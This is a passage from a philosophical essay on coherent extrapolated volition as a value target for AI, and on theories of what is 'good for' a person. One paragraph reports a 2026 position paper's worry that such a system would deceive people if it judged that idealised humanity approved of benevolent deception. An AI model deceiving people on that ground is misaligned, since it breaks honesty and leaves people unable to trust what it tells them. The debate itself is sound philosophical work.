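Railton's A+ also knows more and thinks better than A. But A+ keeps A's ends except where information changes them, while Fred's wish to be a better person could remove a hatred that might persist however much he learned. Because coherent extrapolated volition models people together, Fred's extrapolated wants also depend partly on who the other people are.

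Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating a person in rounds, to avoid the circularity of letting an idealised self choose its own idealisation. A system could ask what Fred would mean by "wiser" if he knew more and thought faster, then use his answer to extrapolate him again. The programmers still have to choose the first round. Yudkowsky admits that different reasonable choices might settle into different final procedures, each best by its own standard, and he doesn't mind which one people get as long as the result is a good place to live. That is sensible for an engineer, but it leaves several candidates for a person's good where a definition would need one.

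### How far to trust an extrapolation

Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of reliability. Spread is how unpredictable an extrapolated want is, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is how inconsistent the want is, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he had none. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the want to Fred as he is now. He would accept a short-distance want as soon as he heard it and a medium-distance one after long education and argument, but a long-distance one would baffle him.

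The system should be much more willing to prevent things than to promote them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can understand today. Yudkowsky thinks this could justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with cheesecake. If spread and muddle become too great, the system should leave the problem alone and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

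Present desires still have some influence under these rules, because a want counts for less the further it is from anything Fred could now accept. By the end of the paper, though, Yudkowsky had decided that the rules might make the original procedure too hard to improve, and he kept them only as possible features of a later arrangement.

### Whose wants count

CEV starts from everyone now alive, including small children and members of uncontacted tribes, but not the dead or other animals. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article in an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives mostly practical reasons for this choice. If leaving animals out is a mistake, the extrapolated wants of living people can correct it, whereas a mistake in including them would be built in.

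Arbital concedes that the same argument would allow the people who build the system to extrapolate only themselves. It replies that "everyone alive" is a simple boundary that people could accept without fighting over the system. A commenter on the page doubts that this boundary is obvious, since others might weight people by their current influence or include everyone who has ever lived. The choice looks more like a compromise to avoid conflict than a finding about whose good matters. With this choice, a dog's good would count only to the extent that people would come to care about it.

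### Agreement and disagreement

For Yudkowsky, extrapolated wants cohere when many people strongly agree and few strongly object. A strong, clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%, so coherence is not a majority vote. He expects some disagreements to disappear because they rest on factual errors, poor thinking or impulses people would rather not have. He also expects hostility to cancel out. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. This is less convincing when a large group despises a small one, because the small group's hostility can't balance it. Yudkowsky allows that 80% of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%.

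Where people's wants diverge, the system should leave their options open. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree on the best pizza toppings, so the system should prevent the first and not interfere with the second. According to Arbital, if people's extrapolated wants did not agree even about the paperclips, there would be reason to suspect that the designers had chosen a silly definition of volition. That is reasonable, but it means the designers judge the definition partly by their existing idea of what helping someone involves. Yudkowsky's paper also allows that humanity may not want anything in the relevant sense, and he insists that the system must not force an agreement.

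The system also needs a way to weigh strong wants against weak ones. Arbital mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of a parliament, meant for people torn between ethical theories, in which delegates spend limited influence on the questions they care about most. Thomas Cederborg found a serious flaw in the original version, where delegates bargain against the prospect that one of them, picked at random, will become dictator. Say that heaven is worth 1 to most people, nothing is worth 0 and hell is worth −100, and that 1% of delegates sincerely want hell for everybody else. For the majority, the lottery is then worth about

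0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is worse than nothing, so the 1% could demand everything in return for calling off the lottery. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agrees that this rules the lottery out. The bargaining rules can therefore greatly affect the outcome, even when everyone's extrapolated wants stay the same.

Arbital suggests a safeguard in case most people turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation. The extrapolated selves of the project's contributors would vote yes or no on the result. If they voted no, the system would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out any part of a person that would ignore other people's welfare if that person had unchecked power. A second no would shut the system down. This might prevent a disaster, but it would make the outcome depend on who had contributed.

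### A plan and a theory of "right"

CEV is a plan for an AI, whereas extrapolated volition, without the "coherent", is a theory of what people mean by "right". Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* explains the theory by comparison with counting. Someone who counts the apples on a table is trying to answer a question that has a definite answer. There can be six apples even if everyone miscounts them, and a pill that changes someone's count does not change the number of apples.

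According to the theory, someone who asks what is right is trying to answer a definite but very complicated question: what would she conclude, starting from her present values and ways of deciding, if she knew more, considered more arguments and understood herself better? Changing her mind by hacking her brain doesn't count as an argument. Her actual mind determines the answer, so a drug that made her want to kill people would not make killing right.

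CEV and the theory can give different answers, because the theory concerns one speaker at one time and CEV combines billions of people. Suppose 90% of humanity would, even after extrapolation, let people own and hurt artificial sentient beings. Without a safeguard, CEV might permit it. But a member of the other 10% could still be right to call it wrong, because her own extrapolation determines what she means by "wrong". Yudkowsky says that CEV has no moral authority and that he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match it.

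People could also support the plan without accepting the theory. Arbital gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither wants an AI that assumes the other's figure, but both would accept one that reasons well from the evidence. Moral opponents might similarly agree on a procedure while each expects it to prove them right. But the scientists both believe that an electron's mass can be learned from evidence, whereas someone who trusts revelation more than reflection may doubt that further reflection would show what is right.

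### Wants about other people

Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, so the answer concerns A's own good. CEV also counts what an extrapolated person wants the system to do with the whole world, and many of these wants may have little to do with her own life. According to Arbital, a small number of people who strongly oppose cruelty to animals could probably prevent it, because most others would gain little from the cruelty. These people's wants would then shape the target even if protecting animals did not benefit them.

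Yudkowsky worries that an infant's mind, extrapolated alone, might not develop a wish to become a human adult. He expects that wish to come from other people's extrapolated wants. This is one of his reasons for not starting with a system that gives each person her own extrapolated wish. He also argues that a collective procedure could later hand decisions to individuals, while an individual procedure could never be undone.

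CEV counts people's wants without guaranteeing that anyone benefits. If extrapolated humanity wanted a universe full of beautiful paintings that nobody would ever see, a system following CEV would produce them. The target would depend on persons because they wanted the paintings, even if the paintings benefited nobody.

### A parliament of one person's selves

A system may have to work out each person's extrapolated wants before it can combine everyone's. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson discussed this problem under the name "personal CEV". In the model they explored, a system simulates many versions of one person, extrapolated from different moments in her life and along different paths. Some of these versions then form a parliament, where they vote on her choices and trade support with one another.

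They wanted to see whether the parliament would meet four objections that Sobel raised against ideal advisors in 1994. One is that a person's outlook changes, so she has a different advisor at each moment, and these advisors may disagree. The parliament can combine their advice by voting. Two others concern an advisor who lives through every possible life, forgets each before starting the next, and finally recovers all the memories. Remembering a life along with all the others may be very unlike living it, and the process might drive the advisor mad. The parliament avoids both problems because no member has to live all the lives.

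Sobel also feared that an advisor used to perfection would think the actual person better off dead, just as someone might think she would be better off dead after severe brain damage. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that the parliament may not remove this worry. They also accept that no member will have the experience to compare every life, and that choosing members at random could fill the parliament with versions of the person who have gone mad.

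These gaps matter less for them than for an ideal advisor theory, because they use personal CEV to discover roughly what someone values, not to define it. If Ana's extrapolated selves voted six to four for music, that could be useful evidence, but it would be strange to claim that the sixth vote made music good for her. This still leaves open what the votes are evidence of. Choosing which selves get to vote raises the same difficulty. A version of Ana who had spent years addicted to heroin might vote for heroin, and anyone who excluded her would already be judging what is good for Ana.

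### Three people on an island

Suppose Ana, Bea and Cleo are the only people on an island, and a system can do two things for them. It can seal a leak that is slowly poisoning their well, which none of them has noticed. It can also turn an empty warehouse into a concert hall, which Cleo dislikes because music has been painful to hear since her illness. Each woman's score for a proposal runs from −10, strongly against, to 10, strongly for. The system acts if the total support minus twice the total opposition is at least 10, a rule invented for this example to make blocking a proposal easier than passing it.

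| Proposal | Ana | Bea | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal the leak, present wants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seal the leak, extrapolated wants | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Build the hall, present wants | −3 | 9 | −8 | −13 |
| Build the hall, extrapolated wants | 4 | 8 | −7 | −2 |

Under extrapolation, the system seals the leak because all three women would want that if they knew about it. Two of them would also want the hall, and their combined 12 points would be enough if Cleo were indifferent. Her opposition blocks the hall, so the system leaves the decision about the warehouse to the three women.

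Dora's extrapolated scores are 10 for sealing the leak and 5 for building the hall. If she replaces Cleo, the leak's total stays at 30, but the hall's rises to 17 and the system builds it. The decision about the hall therefore depends on who lives on the island, though this replacement doesn't change the decision about the leak.

### What convergence leaves of persons

E(m) is the ranking of outcomes that extrapolation produces from a starting mind m. If E(m) were the same ranking, r, for every possible mind, it would not matter who lived on the island. A system could learn r equally well from Ana or an intelligent wasp, so Ana's mind would only be evidence for the target. The natural explanation would be that every mind had discovered the same independent facts about value, as many objectivists would expect.

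Extrapolated volitions might also converge because the procedure has erased the minds it started from. Yudkowsky jokes about a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and reads his wishes from its waving leaves. Such a process could give everyone the same volition. Convergence is therefore impressive only if people would recognise the changes that lead to it as improvements.

According to Arbital's moral theory, not all minds would converge. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible could know every fact and hear every argument, and it would still keep making paperclips without any error in its reasoning. A moral realist might reply that the machine has missed something, but would then have to say what, since it predicts and plans perfectly well.

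That leaves the possibility that E(m) is r for every human but not for every mind. Neither replacing Ana with another human nor reversing her present desires would then change r, but replacing humanity with intelligent wasps might. The ranking would depend on what humans have in common, such as their emotions and how they respond to arguments, and not on anything that distinguishes Ana from Cleo.

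But a system following a shared ranking can still treat individuals differently. If r ranks highest the outcomes in which people live lives that suit them, the system might help Ana return to the violin and help Cleo find something else, because their constitutions differ. Their extrapolated selves would agree on both recommendations. Agreement on a ranking doesn't ensure that individuals are treated differently, because people might also converge on one that ignored such differences.

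If the target were set by what humans converge on, it would not depend on the current wants of Ana or any other individual, but it might still depend on desire. Much of what people share is dispositions to want things under certain conditions, so Railton's difficulty with dispositions also applies to the whole species. Anyone who thinks cruelty would be bad for its victims even if all humans approved of it after reflection will want a different foundation.

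Agreement within a group also isn't the same as convergence. Two juries may hear the same evidence and, after discussion, agree on opposite verdicts. CEV includes people's influence on one another, so the islanders might come to want a concert hall mainly because Bea is persuasive. A system that found perfect agreement would have to vary the group and the order of discussion to learn whether the result depended on either.

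According to Arbital, it is unlikely that all human beings are asking the same underlying moral question. Realistically, then, people might converge on some matters, such as poisoned wells, and continue to disagree on others.

### The objection to a hidden common goal

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) object to any search for a goal that humanity shares without knowing it, and they regard CEV as perhaps the purest example. They read it as attributing every moral disagreement to misunderstanding, too little time or computing power, or impulses that people's best selves would reject. They think societies contain fundamental disagreements and hold together anyway, because laws, courts, legislatures and everyday norms keep conflicts under control. A system that pursued a supposed common goal might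 impose one group's values on the rest.

They draw on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who holds that people have the "thick" morality of their own culture, full of local detail, and do not build it on a universal core. Someone brought up in such a morality can't easily tell which parts other cultures share, and violations of the purely local parts upset her as much as violations of the shared ones. A morality that pleased everyone would have to be very thin, if it existed at all.

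In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that rational people would agree on a single ethics if they could talk for long enough under ideal conditions. The paper compares it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace without contradiction. It also cites research to argue that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. This is a good reason not to expect ordinary debate to end moral conflict. It bears less directly on CEV, because no real person has had fifty extra years of reflection or shed all the impulses she disowns, so neither critics nor defenders of CEV have evidence from those conditions.

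The best reply from CEV's defenders is that it doesn't require a hidden goal to exist. Yudkowsky lists mistakes and unwelcome impulses as sources of disagreement, but he also considers what to do if removing them doesn't produce enough agreement. The system would then act only on whatever agreement it found. Extrapolated humanity might even agree on a constitution or a legislature, the kinds of institution Leibo and colleagues favour.

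The two sides also disagree about a thought experiment of Yudkowsky's in which al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence ask what advice they would give an atheist in their position. The atheist would never agree to follow the Qur'an, so they look for advice that he and they could accept from each other. Yudkowsky thinks they would settle on extrapolating everyone's volition. The programmers and the atheist would then agree only on a procedure, though Leibo and colleagues read this as the discovery of a single volition that they share. The programmers still expect humanity to come to accept Islam, and Yudkowsky would rather they kept expecting it, so that they aren't tempted to interfere.

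This answers the objection that CEV assumes people agree, but not the objection that it imposes a standard on them. Somebody has to decide that more knowledge and longer reflection improve a person's wants, and Leibo and colleagues argue that standards of good reasoning also vary between communities. Yudkowsky accepts that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision. Consent is also a problem. People often obey a court that rules against them because they regard its procedures as legitimate, but someone CEV overrules hasn't agreed to anything, even if a model of her would have. Yudkowsky wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. He makes an exception for a superintelligence partly because people are bad at extrapolating one another's volitions and too fond of interfering.

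More recent papers criticize other parts of the proposal. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) denies that human values define a unique, static target, and separates the problem of choosing a target from the problems of learning what people want and tracking the target as it changes. CEV would rely on a single extrapolation for much of this work, so an error there could ruin the whole result. Like Yudkowsky, *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats current wishes as an unreliable guide, but it does not assume that human flourishing has one coherent endpoint.

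*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down". A CEV system would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity approved of some benevolent deception, so the paper proposes fixed requirements, including honesty, that no extrapolated want could override. Yudkowsky's paper answers proposals of this kind by saying that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights for the system to respect, he would get at least three wrong. That is a reason for caution about any such list, but the programmers could also get the extrapolation wrong, and an error in a short list would probably be easier to notice.

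Walzer's point about thinness matters most for individual lives. Yudkowsky thought CEV might provide only emergency help for civilisation, and he hoped any lasting rules would be few and would not try to optimise every detail of people's lives. On that version, the system would stop the poison from reaching Ana's well but let her choose whether to go back to music, and she would probably decide based on her present desires.

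## What it means for something to be good for a person

The attempt to tie an AI's value target to persons without following their current desires relies heavily on the phrase "good for". If going back to the violin would be good for Ana, that should be different from its merely being a good thing that involves her. Some philosophers deny that there is a difference, and those who accept it disagree about what it is.

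### Moore's challenge

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore questioned whether there is a kind of goodness that belongs to one person. When Ana says that music is "good for me", she might mean that music is a good thing and that she has it, in which case only the music is hers. Or she might mean that her having music is good. In that case it is good absolutely, not just for her, and everyone else has as much reason to bring it about as she has.

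Moore was attacking egoism, the view that each person should treat her own happiness as her only end. He thought a person's happiness could not be the only proper end unless it were the only good thing there is. Egoism would then imply that Ana's happiness is the only good thing, that Bea's is too, and so on for everyone else, which is a contradiction. Rosati (2007) suspects that Moore thought of goodness much as people think of truth. If Ana wrongly believes that a concert starts at eight, calling this "true for her" would be odd because it comes too close to endorsing a mistake.

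In 2004 Donald Regan turned the challenge into a dilemma. If a person's good depends on her own evaluation of her life, the "for" has a clear meaning, but a life of trivial pursuits would be as valuable as Bach's or Darwin's if the person living it were equally satisfied, and it would have as strong a claim on other people's help. If a person's good depends on excellence instead, Bach's life is better than the trivial one, but "for Bach" only identifies whose life the excellence occurred in. As Rosati reports, Regan concludes that "good for" is a chimera, because the "for" either undermines the "good" or adds nothing to it.

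The first half of the dilemma isn't very troubling. People can admire Darwin's life more than a contented stamp collector's without thinking Darwin was better off, and a doctor has as much reason to relieve the collector's pain as Darwin's. The second half is harder to answer. If playing well is excellent, someone who says it is also good for Ana has to explain what the second claim adds to the first.

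Regan thinks the good consists of pleasurable experiences of worthy objects and activities, and he expects this to include everything other philosophers would call good for someone. A system pursuing Regan's good might therefore send Ana to the same rehearsals as a system pursuing what is good for Ana, but the first system would treat her as a place where something good can happen. Regan also argues that when what is good for one person conflicts with what is good for another, weighing the two requires a goodness that isn't goodness for either of them. Rosati thinks this argument can be answered but leaves the answer for another occasion.

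### Sacrifices and windfalls

Everyday judgements seem to need the distinction that Moore rejected. Tenenbaum, in *Good and Good For*, describes Teresa, who gives up a promising career in music to help poor people abroad. She has just rescued a group of children from a cave, breaking many of her bones, and she can't get medical treatment. It would be absurd for a friend to tell her that her life could hardly be going better, even though few people have done so much good. In another case, borrowed from the film *Body Heat*, Matty murders her rich husband and frames Ned, who spends the rest of his life in prison. Matty has done something awful, but she is doing very well for herself, with a successful career as a lawyer in a tropical paradise.

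Moore's defenders can reply that Teresa's pain is bad absolutely and occurs in her life, while most of the good she did occurs in the children's lives. They can also say that Matty's pleasures are good, or would be if she hadn't obtained them by murder. Another of Tenenbaum's cases is harder for them to explain. Paris inherits a fortune from a young relative she never knew existed. An impartial observer sees a death and a transfer of money, and has no reason to care whether the money goes to Paris or to somebody else, but Paris does care, and it seems reasonable that she should.

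Tenenbaum nevertheless thinks "good" is the primary notion. He proposes to explain "good for" as a way in which certain things persistently appear good to certain people. His cases show that people need to distinguish the two notions, but they don't show which is more basic. He also argues that a theory that treats being good and being good for someone as separate properties should explain how they are related and why anyone ought to care whether something is good for someone.

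### Rosati's reply

Rosati thinks that Moore misread the structure of the claim. He took "x is good for p" to mean

(x is good) for p

so that plain goodness was one of its parts. Rosati proposes

xGp

where G is a single relation between a thing and a person. "This hammer is good for driving nails" works in a similar way. It doesn't first credit the hammer with intrinsic value and then add a note about nails. So there is no reason to expect that someone who calls music good for Ana is really talking about absolute goodness and its location.

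This deals with Moore's two readings, but Regan could still ask what G is and why it matters. Rosati describes G as a relation of fit. A pursuit may come to fit Ana partly because she changes, as when someone grows into a demanding job, but the standard is always whether the pursuit suits her rather than the reverse. What suits her depends partly on her being an autonomous agent who can direct her own life.

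On Rosati's account, what fits Ana matters because Ana matters. Rosati therefore calls "good for" a form of extrinsic value, meaning that its source, the value of the person, lies outside the thing that has it. Friendship can still be good for Ana directly, and not merely as a means to something else, even though it matters because she does. This gives Rosati an answer to the second half of Regan's dilemma, since "for Ana" now names the person whose value makes the friendship important, and not just the life in which it occurs.

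Rosati holds that Ana has value, and not only to herself, so what is good for her gives everyone some reason to act. Philosophers call such reasons agent-neutral, while agent-relative reasons apply only to particular people. Moore thought that everyone could have a reason to promote Ana's good only if her having it was good absolutely. Rosati accepts that everyone has a reason but traces it to the value of Ana herself.

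Jan Narveson objected that if something satisfies one of his desires, it doesn't follow that anyone else has a reason to help him get it. Rosati agrees, but she denies that a person's good consists in satisfying her desires. Richard Kraut pointed out that each of us needs help from only a few people. Rosati replies that a reason can apply to everyone and still usually be outweighed by other reasons. People are best placed to help those they know well, and parents have special obligations to their children. Helping is also risky, because an adult's good consists partly in actively pursuing a way of life herself, and a helper who takes over may damage the good he is trying to promote. If that is right, a system whose target was Ana's good would often have reason to leave decisions to her, even when it knew more than she did.

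Rosati also tries to show what people would lose by giving up the notion of something being good for a person. They use it when they bring up children, make social policy and choose how to live. Someone choosing among many worthwhile activities usually asks which she would enjoy more or which would make her happier in the long run. Regan would have to explain these choices without any notion of self-interest. In Rosati's view, he can describe a person who acts on her desires at the expense of the good, but that isn't the same as acting for her own benefit.

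The value of persons is the least developed part of the account. As a first approximation, Rosati says that persons are valuable because they are intrinsic sources of legitimate demands on others, and she admits that this doesn't take us very far. Regan sees no special worth in persons, and nothing in Rosati's argument would change his mind. She is only trying to explain how "good for" could name a real and important property if persons have this worth, not to prove that they have it. She adds that if there is no such property, there might be no property of plain goodness either.

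### Korsgaard and the fish

Rosati defends "good for" without claiming that it is prior to every other kind of goodness. Korsgaard (2014) goes further in *On Having a Good*, holding that "good for" is prior to "good" and that everything good is good for someone. Her view reverses Moore's, which tried to do without "good for" and explain everything by plain goodness.

Korsgaard later gives a fuller argument, which starts with tools, in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (2025). A good hammer has to be heavy enough to drive a nail but light enough for someone to control. The lightness makes the person better at pounding with the hammer, but it doesn't make the hammer itself better at pounding. Even the heavy, flat head is an advantage only because the hammer's users have arms and hands, and a hammer would be no use to a fish. So a hammer's goodness is goodness for a certain kind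 of creature, although it seemed to be a matter of how well the hammer performs its function.

For ends such as friendship, Korsgaard considers an explanation based on the work of the political philosopher John Rawls. On this account, an end is good if it is rational for people to want it as part of their life plans, and achieving it is good for those people. This partly explains why friendship is good, whereas Moore could say only that friendship has the property of goodness.

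Korsgaard keeps the idea of plain goodness. She thinks that people have the concept because they face the practical problem of deciding what ends to pursue. To call something "just plain good" is to conclude that it is worth pursuing, at least if there is a morally acceptable way of doing so. Everything plainly good must be good for someone, which she calls the ontological priority of "good for". Something can be good for someone without being plainly good, however. A steely heart and a steady aim are good for someone who hopes to earn his living as an assassin, but nobody need help him develop them. Plain goodness has normative priority, because only creatures who see some ends as worth pursuing can see a benefit as a kind of goodness.

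On Korsgaard's view, value came into existence with life, and a beautiful painting that nobody will ever see has no value. She also concludes that it makes no sense to add up the good of different people.

Korsgaard's argument about tools is convincing, but it doesn't show that all good ends are good because they are good for people. A hammer exists for its users, whereas someone who values an unseen painting doesn't think of it as a tool. The explanation of friendship supports the claim only for some ends. Future generations are also a problem. Suppose that one energy policy would lead to a happy population in two centuries and another would lead to a miserable population of different people. The first policy seems better, but the happy people would not exist under the second, so it is unclear whether the first is better for them. Korsgaard would have to say that existence can benefit a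 person, or find another explanation for why the first policy seems better.

A value target limited to persons requires "good for" to be a real relation. That could be true even if unseen paintings were also valuable, so the target doesn't depend on her general claim.

### People who are good for themselves

Theunissen (2023), in *Explaining the Value of Human Beings*, also treats all value as value for someone or something. She argues that this includes the value of human beings, and that their value lies in their capacity to be good for themselves. She disagrees with a tradition inspired by Kant, which holds that persons have a value that isn't value for anyone.

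The argument she opposes starts from the claim that a means is worth something only if its end is. Spreading misinformation might help a white nationalist cause, but that is no reason to do it, because the cause is pernicious. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and David Velleman, extend the claim from ends to persons, so that what is good for someone matters only if that person matters. This chain of dependence then has to stop at a being whose value doesn't depend on being good for anything, or it would go on for ever.

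Theunissen used to accept that what is good for people matters only if people matter, and disputed only the conclusion that people's value can't be relational. She now rejects the premise too. She argues that engaging with a work of art uses a person's imagination, emotions and intellect, and that using these powers is part of what is good for that person. This is enough to explain why the experience is valuable, and adding that the person is valuable explains nothing more.

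Theunissen still believes that people are valuable. Humans value things, in the sense that they have ends, such as a friendship or a vocation, that organise what they do. They live well by valuing appropriate things in the right way, and living well is good for them. This is what she means by "good for ourselves". She considers the simpler idea that people are valuable because they are good for one another. But then Ana's value would depend on her role in other people's lives, and people should recognise her value whatever that role is.

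Moore's followers would object that if Ana's value is value for Ana, it is unclear why Bea should care about it. Theunissen answers with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that anyone can see that pain is bad for the sufferer and so has a reason to want it to stop. Nagel thought that some personal ambitions, such as climbing Mount Kilimanjaro, give reasons only to the person who has them. Theunissen disagrees, because people with no interest in mountains can see why the climb is good for the climber. It takes skill, training, knowledge of the place and trust in one's companions. But Bea could understand this and still ask why it gives her a reason to help, so Theunissen's answer depends on Nagel's further claim that a good everyone can recognise is a good that concerns everyone.

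### Where Rosati and Theunissen part

The two have a lot in common. Theunissen quotes Rosati's formula with approval, treats the relation as one of fit, and agrees that one person's good gives other people reasons. They differ over what explains what:

- For Rosati, Ana matters, and therefore what is good for Ana matters.
- For Theunissen, Ana can live a life that is good for her, and therefore Ana matters.

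Anyone who held both views would be close to arguing in a circle. Ana would matter because she can have a good life, and her good life would matter because she matters. Theunissen's earlier position ran this risk because it combined her explanation of people's value with the idea that their good matters only if they matter. Giving up that idea removes the problem.

Rosati's account isn't circular either, but it could become so. She says persons are sources of legitimate demands. If the main demand is that others care about a person's good, she needs to explain why that demand is legitimate without appealing to the importance of that good. A demand for respect might be a better starting point.

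Theunissen treats "good for" as basic rather than defining it, and says that "beneficial", "fitting" and "promotes her flourishing" are different ways of saying the same thing. So we learn nothing new if we are told that music is good for Ana because it helps her flourish. The informative part of the theory is its claim about human powers, which needs its own defence.

Theunissen's theory also has a moral problem that Rosati's avoids. If Matty's comfortable life is good for her, then the capacity that makes people valuable includes a capacity to benefit from murder. Theunissen replies that virtue is part of living well. She describes a relative who gets in touch only when she needs something and asks about other people's health without much interest. We wish the relative cared more, partly for her own sake, because she is missing the pleasure of real friendship. That seems right about the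 relative, but it is much less clear that Matty is worse off than she looks. Railton, by contrast, allowed that cruelty could be good for someone. If Rosati allowed this too, her view would imply that everyone had some reason to help the cruel person, though presumably a weak one that other reasons would outweigh.

### Three analyses

Theunissen thinks the relation can't be defined, but other philosophers have tried to define it. In the formulas below, G(x, p) means that a thing x is good for a person p.

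Stephen Darwall analyses a person's good by way of care:

G(x, p) if and only if one ought to want x for p out of care for p

Darwall's formula is that what is good for a person is what one ought to want for her insofar as one cares about her. Anyone who cares about Teresa ought to want a doctor to set her bones, even if the supplies would do more good elsewhere, so the formula explains why her rescue work was a sacrifice. The formula would be circular if caring about Teresa just meant wanting what is good for her. Darwall replies that concern for a person is basic and that its object is the person herself. Rosati doesn't think the analysis succeeds, but she finds a deep insight in it, that a person's welfare is what one ought to want for her out of an appreciation of her value.

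An example in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* (Barrett 2025) raises a different difficulty. A parent tells her adult child, who is thriving in a life of debauchery and villainy, that she wants the child to be virtuous for the child's own sake, even if this makes the child worse off. The parent doesn't seem confused. If someone who cares about the child should want this, Darwall's formula implies that virtue is good for the child after all. Someone who believes the parent would have to say that caring about a person can require wanting more for them than their own good.

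Moore's followers offer an analysis that locates goodness in a life:

G(x, p) if and only if x is good absolutely and x occurs in p's life

If a hospital hangs a Picasso in the room of a permanently comatose patient, something good is now part of her surroundings, but as Rosati observes, her life seems to go no better than it would with bare walls. Regan can avoid implying that the painting benefits her by counting only pleasurable experiences of worthy things. His version also gives the right answer for Cleo, who finds music painful. But if an hour of musical pleasure moved from Ana's life to Bea's, the formula would imply that the same amount of absolute good existed in a different location. The formula is consistent with Ana no longer having the hour, but it can't easily explain why the change should matter more to her than to an impartial observer. Paris's inheritance raised the same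 difficulty.

The subjectivist account of "good for" mentioned earlier can be written in the same way, with a third party, s, whose attitude creates the value:

G(x, p) relative to s if and only if s favours x for p's sake

If Ana's mother favours a return to music for Ana's sake and her father favours the office job for Ana's sake, then music is good for Ana relative to her mother and the job is good for her relative to her father. There is no further fact about which parent is right. An abandoned baby with an infection is a harder test. The baby has no attitude towards antibiotics, and nobody who knows about the baby cares. A subjectivist can answer that antibiotics are good for the baby relative to anyone who favours treating sick children for their own sake, including people who have never heard of this one. That verdict is right, but on this account it depends on such people existing.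 It seems more natural to say they favour antibiotics because antibiotics would do the baby good.

### The stranger on the train

The simplest desire theory makes the beneficiary's own desire decisive:

G(x, p) if and only if p desires x

Derek Parfit's best-known objection to the desire theory of well-being concerns a stranger on a train. A traveller talks to her, learns that she is ill, and comes to want her to be cured. They never meet again, and she later recovers without his hearing about it. His desire is satisfied, but it is hard to believe that his life has gone any better.

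Barrett argues that even if the traveller hears the news and has wanted the cure all along, the stranger's recovery still doesn't seem to benefit him. People also want wars to end in countries they will never visit. And if someone's strongest desire is to give a huge sum to charity at great cost to himself, the theory implies that giving it isn't a sacrifice, since he is getting what he most wants. Barrett calls this the scope problem, because the theory counts desires that have nothing to do with the person's welfare. Correcting people's desires doesn't solve this problem, since a fully informed traveller might want the stranger's recovery even more.

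Mark Overvold suggested counting only desires that can't be satisfied unless the person exists at the time. This excludes the desire for the stranger's cure. But it still includes a desire to do one's duty, and doing one's duty may be the sacrifice itself.

Barrett offers a simpler solution. Philosophers usually describe a desire by the person who has it, its object and its strength. He adds a fourth element, the target, meaning the one for whose sake the person has the desire. This gives

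D(A, x, s, t)

which says that A desires x with strength s for the sake of t. (Barrett's "target" is a feature of a desire, not the value target of an AI system.) A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own. The same person wants the same thing equally strongly in both cases, so the first three elements can't explain the difference.

A sceptic might say that the father just has two different goals, such as his daughter's happiness and his own pride, and wants the award as a means to one of them. Barrett answers with the example of a friend's child in danger. Someone might want the child to be safe as an end in itself, and still want it for the child's sake, the parents' sake or nobody's in particular.

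The desire theory then becomes

G(x, p) if and only if p desires x for p's own sake

The traveller presumably wants the stranger to recover for her sake, so her recovery doesn't benefit him. Parents often want their children to do well both for the children's sake and for their own, so the theory implies that parents benefit when their children do well.

Critics can change the example so that the traveller wants the stranger to be cured for his own sake. Barrett replies that if the traveller had felt an immediate and deep connection with the stranger, her recovery might well benefit him, as a close friend's would. Without some such story, the desire seems as pointless as wanting exactly 92 friends, and every desire theory needs a separate answer to pointless desires. Barrett also denies that his formula is circular. Whether someone wants something for their own sake is a psychological fact,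 and people can want things for someone's sake without believing that they will make that person better off, as the parent who wants a virtuous child does.

Barrett's solution handles the train case well, but it may exclude too much. Suppose Teresa wants her bones to heal only so that she can go back to helping children, and wants nothing for her own sake. Few people are this selfless, though many are selfless enough to harm themselves. Barrett's formula implies that healing wouldn't be good for Teresa. He allows desire theorists to idealise, so he could appeal to what she would want if she were better informed. But she already knows how badly she is hurt. She lacks concern for herself, and more information might not change that.

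### Wanted by someone, good for someone

The stranger's recovery satisfies the traveller's desire, but it benefits the stranger, not the traveller. Depending on someone's desires is therefore different from being good for that person, even if Barrett is right that desires determine what is good for people. On Barrett's theory, only desires of a particular kind determine what is good for the traveller, and his wish for the stranger's recovery isn't one of them.

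The desire-swap test therefore doesn't distinguish a change in the traveller's good from a change in his concern for other people. If he stops caring about the stranger, a target made up of everything he wants will no longer include the stranger's cure, though he has lost nothing that was good for him. Making the target independent of his desires wouldn't help either, since a target of beautiful paintings is also independent of them and may do nothing for him.

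Coherent extrapolated volition can't explain what is good for each person either, because it counts desires whether people have them for their own sake or someone else's. A system that aimed at the traveller's good would have to consider only the desires he has for his own sake, as Barrett does, or use facts about him other than his desires. A target that covered both the traveller and the stranger could still include her recovery. On an objectivist view, it would include her recovery because of what illness does to her, whether or not anyone on the train had wanted her to get well.

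## What ties a good to a person once desires are set aside

If recovery is good for an ill stranger whether or not anyone wants it, something about her other than a desire must make it good. It could be how illness feels to her, what kind of creature she is, or her ability to value things and act on her values. Or perhaps health, like friendship, simply benefits anyone who has it. Each answer gives an AI system a different value target, and some still depend partly on desires.

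### A newborn's good

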